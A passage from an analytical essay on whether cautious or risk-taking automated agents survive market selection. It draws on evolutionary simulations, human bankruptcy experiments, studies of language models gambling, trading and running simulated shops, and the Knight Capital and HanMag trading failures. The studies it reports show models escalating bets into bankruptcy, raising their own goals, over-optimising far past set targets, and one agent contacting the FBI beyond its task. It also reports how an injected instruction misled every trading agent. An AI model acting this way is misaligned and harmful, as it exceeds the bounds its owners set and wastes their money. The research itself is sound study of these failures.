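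The result changes if an unguarded bad round leaves nothing. Any failure rate above zero then ends in extinction, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A guardrail that fails in 1 percent of bad rounds lets through an average of one fatal loss per 1,000 rounds, or about four years if a round is a trading day. The chance of a fatal loss in the first 100 rounds is just under 10 percent, and the guarded design will usually be far ahead until one occurs. In the twenty-round example, its owner had about 55 times as much as the owner of the bounded design. The guarded design would therefore look better in most comparisons made before the fatal loss, and more owners would probably adopt it.

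Even an unreliable guardrail can make an aggressive design grow faster by reducing its ordinary losses, but preventing total loss requires either a guardrail that never fails or some capital that the system cannot reach.

### Simulations of risk-taking

Whether selection favors caution also depends on how success turns into growth. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history, and population size*, simulated populations of 10 to 1,000 animals, half cautious and half risk-taking at the start. Population size stayed constant, and each run continued until one type took over. Each generation, a cautious animal received a payoff of 10, while each risk-taker independently received 5 or 15 with equal probability. When expected offspring were proportional to payoff, the cautious type took over in 53 to 56 percent of runs, regardless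 of population size.

A population of two shows where this small advantage comes from. The cautious animal always gets 10, and the risk-taker is equally likely to get 5 or 15. The cautious animal's chance of being the parent of each offspring is 10/15 if the risk-taker gets 5 and 10/25 if it gets 15. The average is 53 percent, even though both animals' payoffs average 10. When each animal faced ten gambles in its lifetime instead of one, wins and losses tended to cancel, and the advantage was no longer detectable.

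Other reproduction rules had much larger effects. When only the top 10 percent of animals reproduced, nearly all the parents were risk-takers who had received 15. When the top 75 percent reproduced, every cautious animal did, and the cautious type had the advantage. Investors who fund only the most profitable tenth of trading programs would be applying something like the first rule, and a regulator who shuts down the worst quarter something like the second. A strict cutoff can also favor caution. When the top 20 percent reproduced and the gamble yielded 25 one time in ten and 8.33 otherwise, the cautious type nearly always took over, because too few risk-takers won to fill the top 20 percent, and cautious animals filled the rest.

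Risk-takers took over more often in larger populations when high payoffs produced disproportionately many offspring. In one set of runs, Kolodny and Stern raised each payoff to the power 1.26 before assigning offspring, which gave risk-takers an average advantage of about 4 percent. The risk-takers took over in 52.5 percent of runs with 10 animals, where chance mostly decided the outcome, 95.5 percent of runs with 100, and all 10,000 runs with 1,000.

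Population size has another effect when all members face the same conditions. Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, modeled organisms that can produce two kinds of offspring. One kind multiplies quickly in good periods and dies quickly in harsh ones, while the other does both slowly. Average growth was highest when about 80 percent of offspring were the fast kind, but extinction was rarest when almost none were. Populations of 100 evolved toward a mix between these two levels. Larger populations moved toward the fastest-growing mix and smaller ones toward safer mixes. A large population is more likely to survive a harsh period because organisms die one at a time, so conditions may improve before all of them are dead. Size would help much less against a software fault that ruined every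 owner within an hour.

Inheritance can reverse the advantage of caution. In *Patrimony and the Evolution of Risk-Taking* (2010), Michael Stern simulated two species competing in an environment with room for about 150 organisms. Each member of the risk-taking species had a 10 percent chance of winning a gamble that raised its expected number of offspring, and losing reduced that number just enough to keep the average unchanged. At the highest level of risk, a winner's expected number of offspring rose tenfold and losers had none. For each setting, Stern ran the competition 10,000 times, each time until one species died out. The cautious species won more often, and its advantage grew with the size of the gamble.

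He then let offspring inherit about 9 percent of their parent's gain or loss in fertility, much as children inherit property. The risk-taking species now won overwhelmingly, even when 90 percent of its members lost and left no offspring. Every member of the next generation then had a parent who won, and inherited part of that win before taking its own gamble, so the family advantage built up over generations. With large enough gambles, the risk-takers could win even if their basic fertility was too low to replace themselves. A trading firm that uses its profits to start more copies of a winning program would benefit similarly if past profits made the new copies more likely to succeed.

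Selection seems to favor risk most strongly in the most recent of these simulations. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, drew 1,000 random strategies for each of 10,000 environments and let them compete for 100 generations. In every generation, each strategy chose between two gambles with rewards of 10 to 100 and varying probabilities. Most of the winning strategies were risk-seeking, meaning that they gave large rewards more than proportional weight. Risk-seeking strategies also won with fewer competitors. Winners tended to be more risk-seeking when there were more competitors, but the trend was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.40).

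However, none of the strategies could lose anything, because Wu and Pulcu used only positive rewards. They also based each strategy's reproduction on the expected reward of its choices rather than the actual outcomes. A 10 percent chance of 100 therefore counted the same as a certain 10, so variance did not hurt a strategy and ruin was impossible.

The overall winner was also less reckless than its label suggests. It raised rewards to the power 1.88, but it also underweighted probabilities, using a formula very close to raising them to the power 1.86. Multiplying the two gives approximately the expected reward raised to the power 1.87, so the strategy ranked gambles almost exactly by their average payoff. The higher power mainly magnified the differences between gambles. For example, a 50 percent chance of 50 is worth 25 on average, and an 80 percent chance of 30 is worth 24. The risk-neutral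 strategy that Wu and Pulcu used for comparison would pick the better gamble only about 69 percent of the time, because its choices were partly random. The winning strategy would pick it almost every time, so its success seems to have come mostly from making fewer mistakes.

### Why the results disagree

The simulations differ in how much a gamble can cost and in whether one bad draw can strike a whole type.

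| Model | Worst result of a gamble | Can one draw strike the whole type? | More successful behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan and Lo, nesting | No offspring | Yes | Mixing the two choices |
| Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues | Many deaths in a harsh period | Yes | A mix, safer in small populations |
| Kolodny and Stern | Half the cautious payoff | No | Depends on who gets to reproduce |
| Stern, no inheritance | No offspring | No | Caution |
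| Stern, with inheritance | No offspring | No | Risk-taking |
| Wu and Pulcu | A smaller expected reward | No | Risk-seeking, with few mistakes |

A type can die out in all of these models, but in the last four rows this happens through losing ground to competitors or a run of separate misfortunes. In Stern's model, each gambler at the highest level of risk has a 90 percent chance of leaving no offspring. If 75 of them gamble separately, the chance that all lose in the same generation is about 0.04 percent. If they shared a single draw, the chance would be 90 percent, and a loss would leave no offspring to benefit from an inheritance. Stern's result and Wu and Pulcu's therefore have little bearing on a design whose copies can all fail together.

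Brennan and Lo's result is limited in a different way, because it assumes that animals cannot learn and that a type that dies out never returns. With automated agents, an owner can switch designs after seeing a competitor fail, and a vendor can reissue a program that ruined all its previous users.

### Whether AI agents fail together

Copies of one program share their faults, and even owners who buy from different vendors may not have independent losses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different language models agree with each other more than they agree with the right answers, especially among larger models and among models from the same company.

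*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in trading. The study gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remainder was correlated across models, more strongly between those that scored higher on general tests of ability. Unlike the earlier study, this one found no significant effect of a shared provider. Averaging over even an unlimited number of such models would leave the remainder with a variance of about 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, so diversification could remove only about half of it. This limit has the same form as Peters and Adamou's, with the correlation *ρ* setting how much risk remains.

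Correlated trading was harmless when the agents had accurate information. In simulated markets, prices followed true values more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then gave every agent commentary containing a claim that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high and an instruction to trade on the lower figure. When language models made up the whole market, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The instruction made this a severe test, and the experiment measured prices rather than bankruptcies. It still shows how one piece of bad information can lead agents from different companies to make the same mistake.

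Guardrail failures can also be correlated. Spending caps that owners set separately will probably fail at different times, but if one vendor supplies the cap along with the agent, a single faulty update could leave every owner without a working cap in the next bad round.

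## Experiments with people and with AI agents

The population models take each type's behavior as given and calculate how losses change the mix of types. Experiments can show how people and AI agents behave when they might go broke. Ryan Oprea turned Dutta and Radner's model of a firm into a game for paid volunteers, and since 2025 several groups have let language models gamble, trade or run a shop with real or simulated money.

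### People who kept too much cash

In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014), each subject managed an account that started with 40 units of cash. Five times a second, the balance moved up or down by a fixed step, with up slightly more likely. Before each of 40 rounds, the subject set a barrier, and the computer paid out any cash above it. Subjects earned money only from these payouts. If the balance fell below zero, the account was bankrupt for the rest of the round. Each round ended at a random moment, and any cash left in the account was lost. The random ending made later payouts worth less, as an interest rate would.

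In both of the experiment's main treatments, a barrier of 7 gave the highest expected earnings. An account with that barrier had a good chance of lasting until the round ended in the high-survival treatment, but only a 15 percent chance in the low-survival treatment. Subjects in the high-survival treatment moved decisively toward 7. Those in the low-survival treatment kept much more cash than they should have, and still did so after gaining experience.

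Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the hoarding, as Oprea shows in the *Supplement to “Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment”* (2014). Cash in the account protects against bankruptcy, but a run of losses or the end of the round can wipe it out, while withdrawn cash is safe. Someone who disliked uncertain earnings would therefore set a barrier below 7, or at zero if they could not bear any uncertainty, taking all 40 units immediately.

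Oprea calculated the best barriers for people with the utility function

*U*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−*x*/*R*)

where a smaller *R* means a stronger dislike of risk. At *R* = 30, the best barrier is 2 in the low-survival treatment and 6 in the high-survival one. The subjects did the opposite and set higher barriers where survival was harder. Loss aversion fits poorly too, since a bankrupt subject kept everything already withdrawn. Oprea's explanation is that people have a bias toward survival and mistakenly treat staying in business as a sign of earning well.

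The bias was hard to remove. In one variation, 23 subjects each set a single barrier for four separate accounts over 50 rounds. At the best barrier, about 11, each account had a one-in-three chance of surviving a round, so at least one of the four would survive in about 80 percent of rounds. Oprea expected the extra feedback to help, and expected people to mind bankruptcy less when it struck only part of a portfolio. But the median barrier in the last rounds was still 23, compared with 24.5 in a control group with one account each. With these settings, a barrier of 23 raises an account's chance of surviving a round to about 74 percent but lowers its expected withdrawals from about 42 units to 37.

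Another 130 subjects could change their barriers during a round. When the best policy gave an 88 percent chance of survival, median barriers settled near the optimum, whether that was about 11 or about 22. When the best policy gave only about a one-in-three chance, subjects chose nearly the same barrier for both optima, and it was well above either one. Going bankrupt affected a subject's next barrier even after Oprea controlled for how much the subject had withdrawn. Some of these subjects may have hoarded to avoid the boredom of sitting out a round. But subjects in the main experiment also hoarded, and they had nothing to do after setting the barrier whether or not they went bankrupt.

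Cautious firms may therefore be common before any firm has failed, because people who run firms dislike going bankrupt. But the subjects were cautious about payouts and had no say in how the account made its money, so the result does not show that they would choose a purchasing agent with a bounded aim. As in Dutta and Radner's model, a fixed ceiling on cash, even one of 23, also only postpones failure. The subjects could learn from bankruptcy, but the experiment had no market selection, because every subject, bankrupt or not, began the next round with another 40 units.

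### Watching other people and choosing a firm to back

Oprea reports that changes to the feedback, parameters and framing failed to eliminate the bias toward hoarding. In the social-learning treatment, subjects in groups of three each saw the barriers and results of the other two, which could show them that lower barriers earned more. Their accounts rose and fell independently, so a lucky hoarder could still outearn a sensible neighbor in any one round. The persistence of the bias suggests that showing people others' choices and results is a weak remedy.

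The investment treatment gave the decision to outsiders. Each round, subjects picked one of two firms that differed only in their barriers, which participants in earlier sessions had chosen. Subjects earned whatever their firm withdrew. An investor who cared only about money would pick the firm whose barrier led to larger expected withdrawals and ignore its chance of bankruptcy, since the investor kept the withdrawals even if the firm went bankrupt.

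This treatment can show whether investors prefer firms that are likely to survive, but not whether capital helps those firms survive or grow. The subjects' choices had no effect on either firm's barrier, cash or bankruptcy, as Oprea told them. If real investors share this bias, cautious firms would raise money more easily than in Dutta and Radner's model, where investors consider only the present value of payouts.

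### Language models that choose their own bets

Some language models often went broke in a game they could leave at any time. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 a game to play a simulated slot machine. A bet won 30 percent of the time and paid three times the stake, so it lost 10 percent of the stake on average, and the best policy was not to play. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and two open models, which anyone can download, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 3.1 8B. All six are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Each model played 1,600 games with a fixed bet of $10 and 1,600 in which it could bet anything from $5 to $100.

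With fixed bets, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1 percent of its games. When models could choose how much to bet, bankruptcy rates ranged from 5 to 72 percent, and LLaMA's rate rose from 0.4 to 72.3 percent. After a loss, models that could choose increased the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 58 percent. With fixed bets, that share rose automatically by an average of 10 percent, because the same $10 is a larger share of a smaller balance.

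Free choice also allowed larger bets, so Lee and colleagues ran a second comparison with equal maximums of $10, $30, $50 and $70. Three of the models played 50 games in each condition, either betting exactly the cap every time or choosing any amount up to it. At every cap, the models went bankrupt more often when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average. GPT-4o-mini's average bet stayed between $15 and $20 even under the $70 cap, but the model kept playing for 17 to 20 rounds. A cap on each bet is thus weak protection if the agent can bet again. A $10,000 limit on each order would have the same weakness in the warehouse, where only a limit on total spending would stop a long series of orders.

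To find out which freedom mattered most, the researchers gave LLaMA a little more of it at each step.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The experimenters set the bet at $70 | 2% |
| The model picks a bet of up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to $70 every round | 85% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to $100 every round | 80% |

Almost all of the increase came when the model could pick a new bet after losing. Some of it may be mechanical, since a player who loses $70 out of $100 can't afford to bet $70 again. In a separate comparison, LLaMA's rate was 6 percent with fixed bets and 82 percent with revisable ones, while Gemma's rates were only 1 and 15 percent. With the fixed bet, LLaMA placed a bet in 56 of its 100 games and Gemma in 21, so part of the difference came from whether the models bet at all.

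Lee and colleagues also changed the internal activity of the two open models, Gemma and LLaMA. They recorded each model's activity when it bet boldly for its situation and when it bet cautiously, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity raised its bets. Removing it reduced bets by about 4 percentage points of the balance for Gemma and 5 for LLaMA. This method changes the agent's tendency to bet instead of restricting it from outside, but the researchers measured its effect on bets, not on bankruptcies.

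### Targets that models raise or ignore

Telling a model to set a target did not make it safer either. In a second task, the same six models could leave safely or choose among three gambles, each of which lost money on average. When the prompt told a model to set its own target balance and stopping point, about 36 percent of games ended in bankruptcy, compared with about 19 percent without that instruction. Each figure comes from 2,400 games per prompt. An open-ended instruction to maximize the final balance made no difference by itself.

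One reason is that the models changed their goals during play. Lee and colleagues found that models that set their own goals raised them in almost half of the games. The share was 25 to 37 percent when counting only goals that a model stated outright. Goals also made the models choose the riskiest gamble more often. Its share of choices rose from 26–32 percent to 38–42 percent, although its expected loss was the same as the safest gamble's.

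A target can be dangerous even if it never changes. A player who started with $100 on the slot machine, bet $10 at a time and refused to stop before reaching $200 would succeed only about a quarter of the time and otherwise lose everything. With a target of $100, the player would have stopped before the first bet. A bounded aim protects an agent when the target is within reach, but in a losing game any target above the starting balance gives the agent a reason to keep gambling.

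Telling models to maximize expected value did help. When the slot-machine prompt included this instruction, the difference in bankruptcies between free and fixed betting narrowed in every model that had shown one. A maximizer given the odds of a losing game stops immediately, so it looks like the most cautious player, but it would behave very differently if the odds were slightly in its favor.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini behave when the task itself sets the target. They ran each model through four simple tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps per task. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity near a set level while random changes pushed it up or down. After each step, the model saw its reward, which fell if the quantity was too high or too low. Both models mostly managed this with one quantity, but when there were two quantities,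 they often began to increase one of them without limit.

In one trial, GPT-4o mini had drifted far above the target for the second quantity by step 28. From step 31 it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time and was 10,984 above the target. The random changes it needed to correct were only a few units per step. In other trials the model kept both quantities near their targets for dozens of steps before the same thing happened. Pihlakas and Kuriakose collected examples of failure without giving total scores, so the rate of such failures remains unclear. Nothing in these tasks could bankrupt an agent, but a purchasing agent that behaved this way would be dangerous even if its owner had told it to buy 500 units and stop.

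Another task had two goals with diminishing returns, and the models often pursued one and dropped the other. A hint to balance the goals improved the results significantly, though some trials still failed after a good start. So changing the stated aim can help, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to that aim over a long run.

In their post *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest that models may copy patterns in their own recent actions, so that one increase leads to another, and that this habit might also explain the gambling results. Lee and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation. When they showed models an example game in which a player kept raising the bets, bankruptcies increased in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. However, copying an example in the instructions is different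 from continuing one's own earlier moves, so this test doesn't rule the explanation out. The cause matters to owners because, if long histories produce the escalation, restarting the agent regularly might prevent it, whereas a better-worded target might not.

### Agents that run a simulated business

Unlike the games in gambling tests, which nobody should play, a shop can be profitable, so an agent that does too little also fails. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them a fee of $2 a day. Agents found suppliers, ordered stock by email, set prices and collected the takings. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson, whose company Andon Labs built the test, ran each of nine models five times and scored them by net worth,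 including cash and unsold stock.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907. One person who did the task for five hours finished with $844. The best of the other seven models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged $594.

Few of these failures were blowups. An agent that did nothing would have lost $2 a day, so its $500 would have lasted 250 days, longer than any model's average run. In the shortest Sonnet run, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived and could not stock the machine. It then tried to close the business, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Sonnet's worst result was $476, a loss of $24.

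The most profitable run had a fault closer to the warehouse problem. Sonnet ordered more goods based on what was left in the machine, instead of restocking from what it already had in storage, so its stock kept growing. Backlund and Petersson call this a degree of mismanagement, but the run still earned the highest score because unsold stock counted toward net worth at its wholesale price. An owner who had to pay for storage or throw away expired snacks would have rated the run lower.

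Later tests made the job longer and more competitive. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, describes Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and its Arena version, in which several agents compete, each running one machine. Other benchmarks from 2026 cover online stores and a supermarket. Most of them judge an agent mainly by the money it has accumulated, so a bankrupt run affects the score only by lowering that total.

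The choice of score can change which agent looks best. Among the nine models in the original test, o3-mini came second by average net worth but only fifth by its worst run. Gemini 1.5 Flash came fifth by average and tied with Sonnet for first by worst run, largely because it did too little business to lose much. Picking agents by their worst result would therefore favor agents that do little as well as safe ones.

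### Trading contests with real money

In Alpha Arena, the research firm Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days, starting on October 18, 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model's only goal was to maximize its trading profit, and it chose the size of its own positions. It could use leverage, which means holding a position larger than the money behind it. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports the final results.

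| Model | Gain or loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 |

No account reached zero, but together the models lost 28 percent of their money in less than three weeks. Trading costs contributed to the losses. Nof1 reported that in early runs the agents traded too often and took small gains that fees erased.

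An agent with an open-ended aim can still set stopping points for individual trades. On October 19, Claude bought a bitcoin position with 20 times leverage and chose two exit prices, one to take a profit and one to limit the loss to about $1,000. The next day the price reached the profit target and the position closed automatically, with a gain of about $1,800 before fees. But Claude had no profit target for the contest as a whole, so the money became available for the next trade. Just before that exit, Claude held positions worth more than seven times its account and was up 23 percent, slightly more than Qwen's winning result, but it finished the contest down 31 percent.

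The exit prices also differ from a guardrail because the agent chose them itself. While designing the prompt, Nof1 found that requiring an exit plan improved performance. The contest's published rules don't include a version with the same models and a firm outside cap on losses, so the contest can't show how such a cap would have affected results.

A later round came closer to testing different aims. It had four contests, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. One, "Monk Mode", emphasized preserving capital, while another required high leverage on every trade. Eight models started each contest with $10,000 and traded American technology stocks for two weeks. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the capital overall, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). That total combines all four contests, so it does not show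 whether changing the aim reduced the losses.

Models behaved very differently under identical instructions. In the contest where they could see their rivals' results, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and had the best result of the round, while Qwen made 1,418. An owner who switches models but keeps the same instructions may therefore get a much more aggressive agent. But each model had only one short run per contest, so luck could account for much of the difference in profits. Nof1 itself warned against naming a best trading model from a single run.

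### Who plays again after a loss

All six model families from Alpha Arena's first season, including those that had lost money, returned for the later round and received a fresh $10,000 for each contest. If GPT-5 had instead carried forward its remaining $3,733, a second loss of the same proportion would have left it with about $1,400. The gambling and vending tests also gave every new run a full stake. Resetting the stakes makes sense for comparing models, but in effect it gives each agent unlimited refinancing.

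Bankruptcy rates alone don't show which betting rule would spread. If 1,000 owners let LLaMA play the slot machine with fixed bets and another 1,000 let it choose its bets, about 996 owners in the first group and 277 in the second would still have money after one game each. The fixed-bet share of owners with money would rise from 50 to 78 percent. After that, the share would depend on whether the bankrupt owners quit, started again with the same rule or copied somebody else. If newcomers copied only the richest tenth of players, they would probably copy many who had let LLaMA choose its bets and won. Kolodny and Stern's simulations showed how strongly a copying rule like that can favor risk-taking.

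Trading contests similarly draw attention to their winners. ThinkAdvisor cites the blog Flat Circle's count of 11 market contests, which found at least one profitable model in every contest but a profitable median model in only two. Someone who looked only at the winners would conclude that AI agents make money in every contest.

None of these experiments tested selection. Such a test would start with equal numbers of open-ended, bounded and guarded agents, let each keep its gains and losses, and add new agents only as copies of the survivors. It would also include some runs in which every copy suffers the same fault at once. In Alpha Arena, people decided what to change, and ThinkAdvisor reports that Nof1 planned to give the next season's models web search, more data and more time to think. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that models need a sophisticated system around them to have any chance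 of making money. Nof1's main business is a system that lets ordinary traders build their own agents. Unlike the contestants, those traders will not get a new $10,000 after each loss.

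## Knight Capital and other trading-algorithm failures

Unlike the agents in the experiments, a trading firm has to keep operating with whatever it has left after an accident. The best-known such accident is Knight Capital's loss in August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the fullest account. Knight's program was supposed to stop at a definite point, but a code change seven years earlier had disabled the check that would have stopped it.

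### How filled orders kept trading

Knight was a broker and a *market maker*, a firm that offers to buy and sell shares with its own money and earns the difference between the two prices. It accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. An automated router called SMARS received orders from Knight's other systems, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An order for 5,000 shares might go out as fifty orders for 100.

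An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each incoming order and stopped sending child orders once the total matched the order's size. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The change broke Power Peg, so if anything switched it on, it would keep sending child orders indefinitely.

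In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to open on August 1. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated it. A technician installed the new code over several days but missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. As a result, the flag activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

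When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it would have to buy back. Closing out these positions cost Knight more than $460 million.

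Some orders for pre-market trading had already reached the same fault, and from about 8:01 that morning an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Later, while the orders were still going out, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on all eight servers.

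### A bounded task whose stopping check had failed

A customer's order for 5,000 shares is complete once 5,000 shares have traded, but Knight's router kept sending orders because the running code did not count the shares already traded. The 500-unit warehouse agent would fail in much the same way if deliveries did not register. Knight therefore shows how much a lost bound can cost, but it is weak evidence about ambitious aims, because nobody had given the router one.

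An ambitious goal, such as making a profit, might even have limited the damage. In 37 of the stocks, prices moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's own trades made up over half the volume. A program that tracked its profits would have had some reason to stop as its trading moved prices, but the router's task did not include profit. Tracking profits only helps if the program has correct prices, however, as a later accident in Korea showed.

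Knight had guardrails, but none could stop the router. One control required order prices to be within 9.5 percent of the market price, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit. Exceeding that limit did not stop the system from sending orders, so the account kept filling while the router ran. Senior employees could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic warnings, and lagged when trading was heavy.

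The SEC notes in a footnote that certain strategies in one of Knight's trading groups shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. So Knight knew how to build this safeguard but hadn't applied it to the router. Perhaps a program that only filled orders seemed harmless. Knight's reviews of its controls never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. If it is right, a bounded design carries its own risk, because an owner who trusts the bound may not add a limit outside it.

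Knight had also had a smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its market-making desks kept using data from a weekend test after trading resumed on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million, or half a percent of its capital. It restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a line to a checklist. These repairs were sensible, but they covered only that system. According to the SEC, Knight did not then examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for some other reason.

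### Who paid to keep Knight going

At the end of June 2012, Knight had about $1.5 billion in equity (assets minus debts). The loss was 31 percent of that, which Knight could absorb on paper, but $433 million of the equity was goodwill and other intangible assets, which cannot settle a trade, and the firm had only $365 million in cash. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012), its quarterly report to the regulator, describes falling order flow, pressure on liquidity and damaged confidence among customers and trading partners, and states that there was "substantial doubt" that the company could continue. It also says that Knight's regulated brokerages met their capital requirements throughout, while the SEC refers to significant capital problems. On either account, Knight was close to ruin within days, although it still had about two thirds of its equity.

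Two weeks before the accident, Knight Capital Group (2012) reported that it had spent $879 million over the years buying back its own shares. If it had kept half of that in cash, it could probably have covered the accident's losses without outside help. Dutta and Radner's model fits Knight to this extent, though it leaves out sudden losses.

The stock exchange left Knight with nearly all the loss. It reviewed trading in 148 stocks and canceled trades in only six, according to The Trade, a magazine for professional investors.

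On August 6, three trading days after the loss, six investors put in $400 million for preferred shares that they could convert into about 73 percent of the company's ordinary shares, at $1.50 each. Knight Capital Group (2012) named them as Jefferies, Blackstone, GETCO, Stephens, Stifel and TD Ameritrade. GETCO was a competitor, but some of the others relied on Knight. Financial Planning's *Knight's Shining Armor* reports that Stifel had been sending Knight 38 percent of its market orders in New York-listed shares, and TD Ameritrade 9 percent.

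The rescuers also got an attractive price. They paid $1.50 a share, and at the end of September Knight's books showed net assets of $4.05 a share, even with all the new shares counted. The existing shareholders, who had owned $14.64 of net assets per share a year earlier, lost most of the company, but the firm itself hardly changed in size. Knight Capital Group (2012) reports total equity of $1.5 billion for September, the same as before the accident, and 1,545 employees, ten more than in June.

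Customers were another possible source of pressure. Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reports that clients, particularly high-frequency traders, stayed away beyond the first days after the accident. Knight's American market-making business traded an average of $20.9 billion in shares a day in the second quarter and $16.7 billion in the third. Some of that drop came from a quiet market, and the company said in October that its market share had substantially recovered, which suggests that most customers who left over the software failure soon returned.

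Knight reported changing its processes and controls, but there is little sign that the rescue changed its aims. Its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said the firm was "getting back to business as usual," though he also told Reuters that it was too early to say whether the strategy would stay the same (carried by Arab News as *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*). Excluding the accident, the market-making business earned 1.04 hundredths of a percent on each dollar traded in the third quarter, the same as a year earlier. That margin is a crude guide to a firm's aims, but a firm pursuing profit less aggressively would probably have earned a different one.

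### Sold twice to firms that trade for profit

Knight merged with GETCO on July 1, 2013, to form KCG Holdings. GETCO was one of the largest electronic market makers and traded at high speed with its own money. Nothing about GETCO suggests that it would have stopped seeking profit once it reached a certain level.

GETCO's advantage in taking over Knight was that it had money and a stake in Knight when Knight needed both. It was not obviously the better-adapted competitor. In June 2013 it had $903 million in equity and 396 employees (KCG, 2013), making it a good deal smaller than Knight had been. The brokerage Themis Trading noted on its blog that GETCO's share of American stock trading had fallen from about 19 percent in 2009 to about 3 percent, and that its market-making business lost $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2013.

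In July 2017, Virtu Financial bought KCG for about $1.4 billion. Virtu was another high-speed market maker, and it had reported only one losing day in 1,238 days of trading when it prepared to go public. Its annual reports describe a risk system that freezes any trading strategy whose revenue moves outside preset limits. The system restricts a program that otherwise takes whatever profit it can find, and it resembles the shutdown that Knight had given to one group but not to the router.

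Knight disappeared as a separate firm, and its business went to owners who were no less interested in profit but pursued it under more thorough limits. This fits the guardrail prediction, but the accident may have had little to do with the change in limits. Virtu had its limits in place before it bought KCG, and the sale came five years after the accident, so it could have happened for many other reasons.

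### HanMag, Everbright and Citigroup

A single trading error put HanMag Securities, a small South Korean broker, out of business. In March 2013 it licensed a program to trade options (contracts to buy or sell later at a set price) on the Korean stock index. Each morning an employee typed in the figures the program used to value the options. On December 12, the employee set the interest calculation to divide the days remaining by 0 instead of 365. The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing* reports that the program offered to sell one option at 0.51 points or buy it at 62.65, when it could be sold for 32.5 and bought for 34.55 on the market. The program had no maximum buying price or minimum selling price.

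HanMag's program was closer to an aggressive optimizer than Knight's router was. It searched for profitable trades and had no target quantity at which it would stop. But it calculated profit from its own valuations, so ruinous trades could register as profitable and the program would keep making them. An employee noticed and unplugged the computer after about two minutes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Accidental Finger Slip Causes Hundreds of Trillions to Vanish*. Song (2014), in *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures*, puts the loss at 46.2 billion won in 143 seconds, against equity of 20 billion won. If the losses built up evenly, the firm had used up its equity after 62 seconds, about 80 seconds before pulling the plug, a kind of kill switch, stopped the trading.

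HanMag asked the Korea Exchange to delay settling the trades, but the exchange paid the other parties the next day from a fund that all its member brokers contribute to. *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error*, a report in the trade magazine Risk, notes that every member lost part of its contribution while the exchange itself paid nothing. Most of the firms that had gained returned the money to HanMag, but a fund called Cassia Capital kept about 36 billion won.

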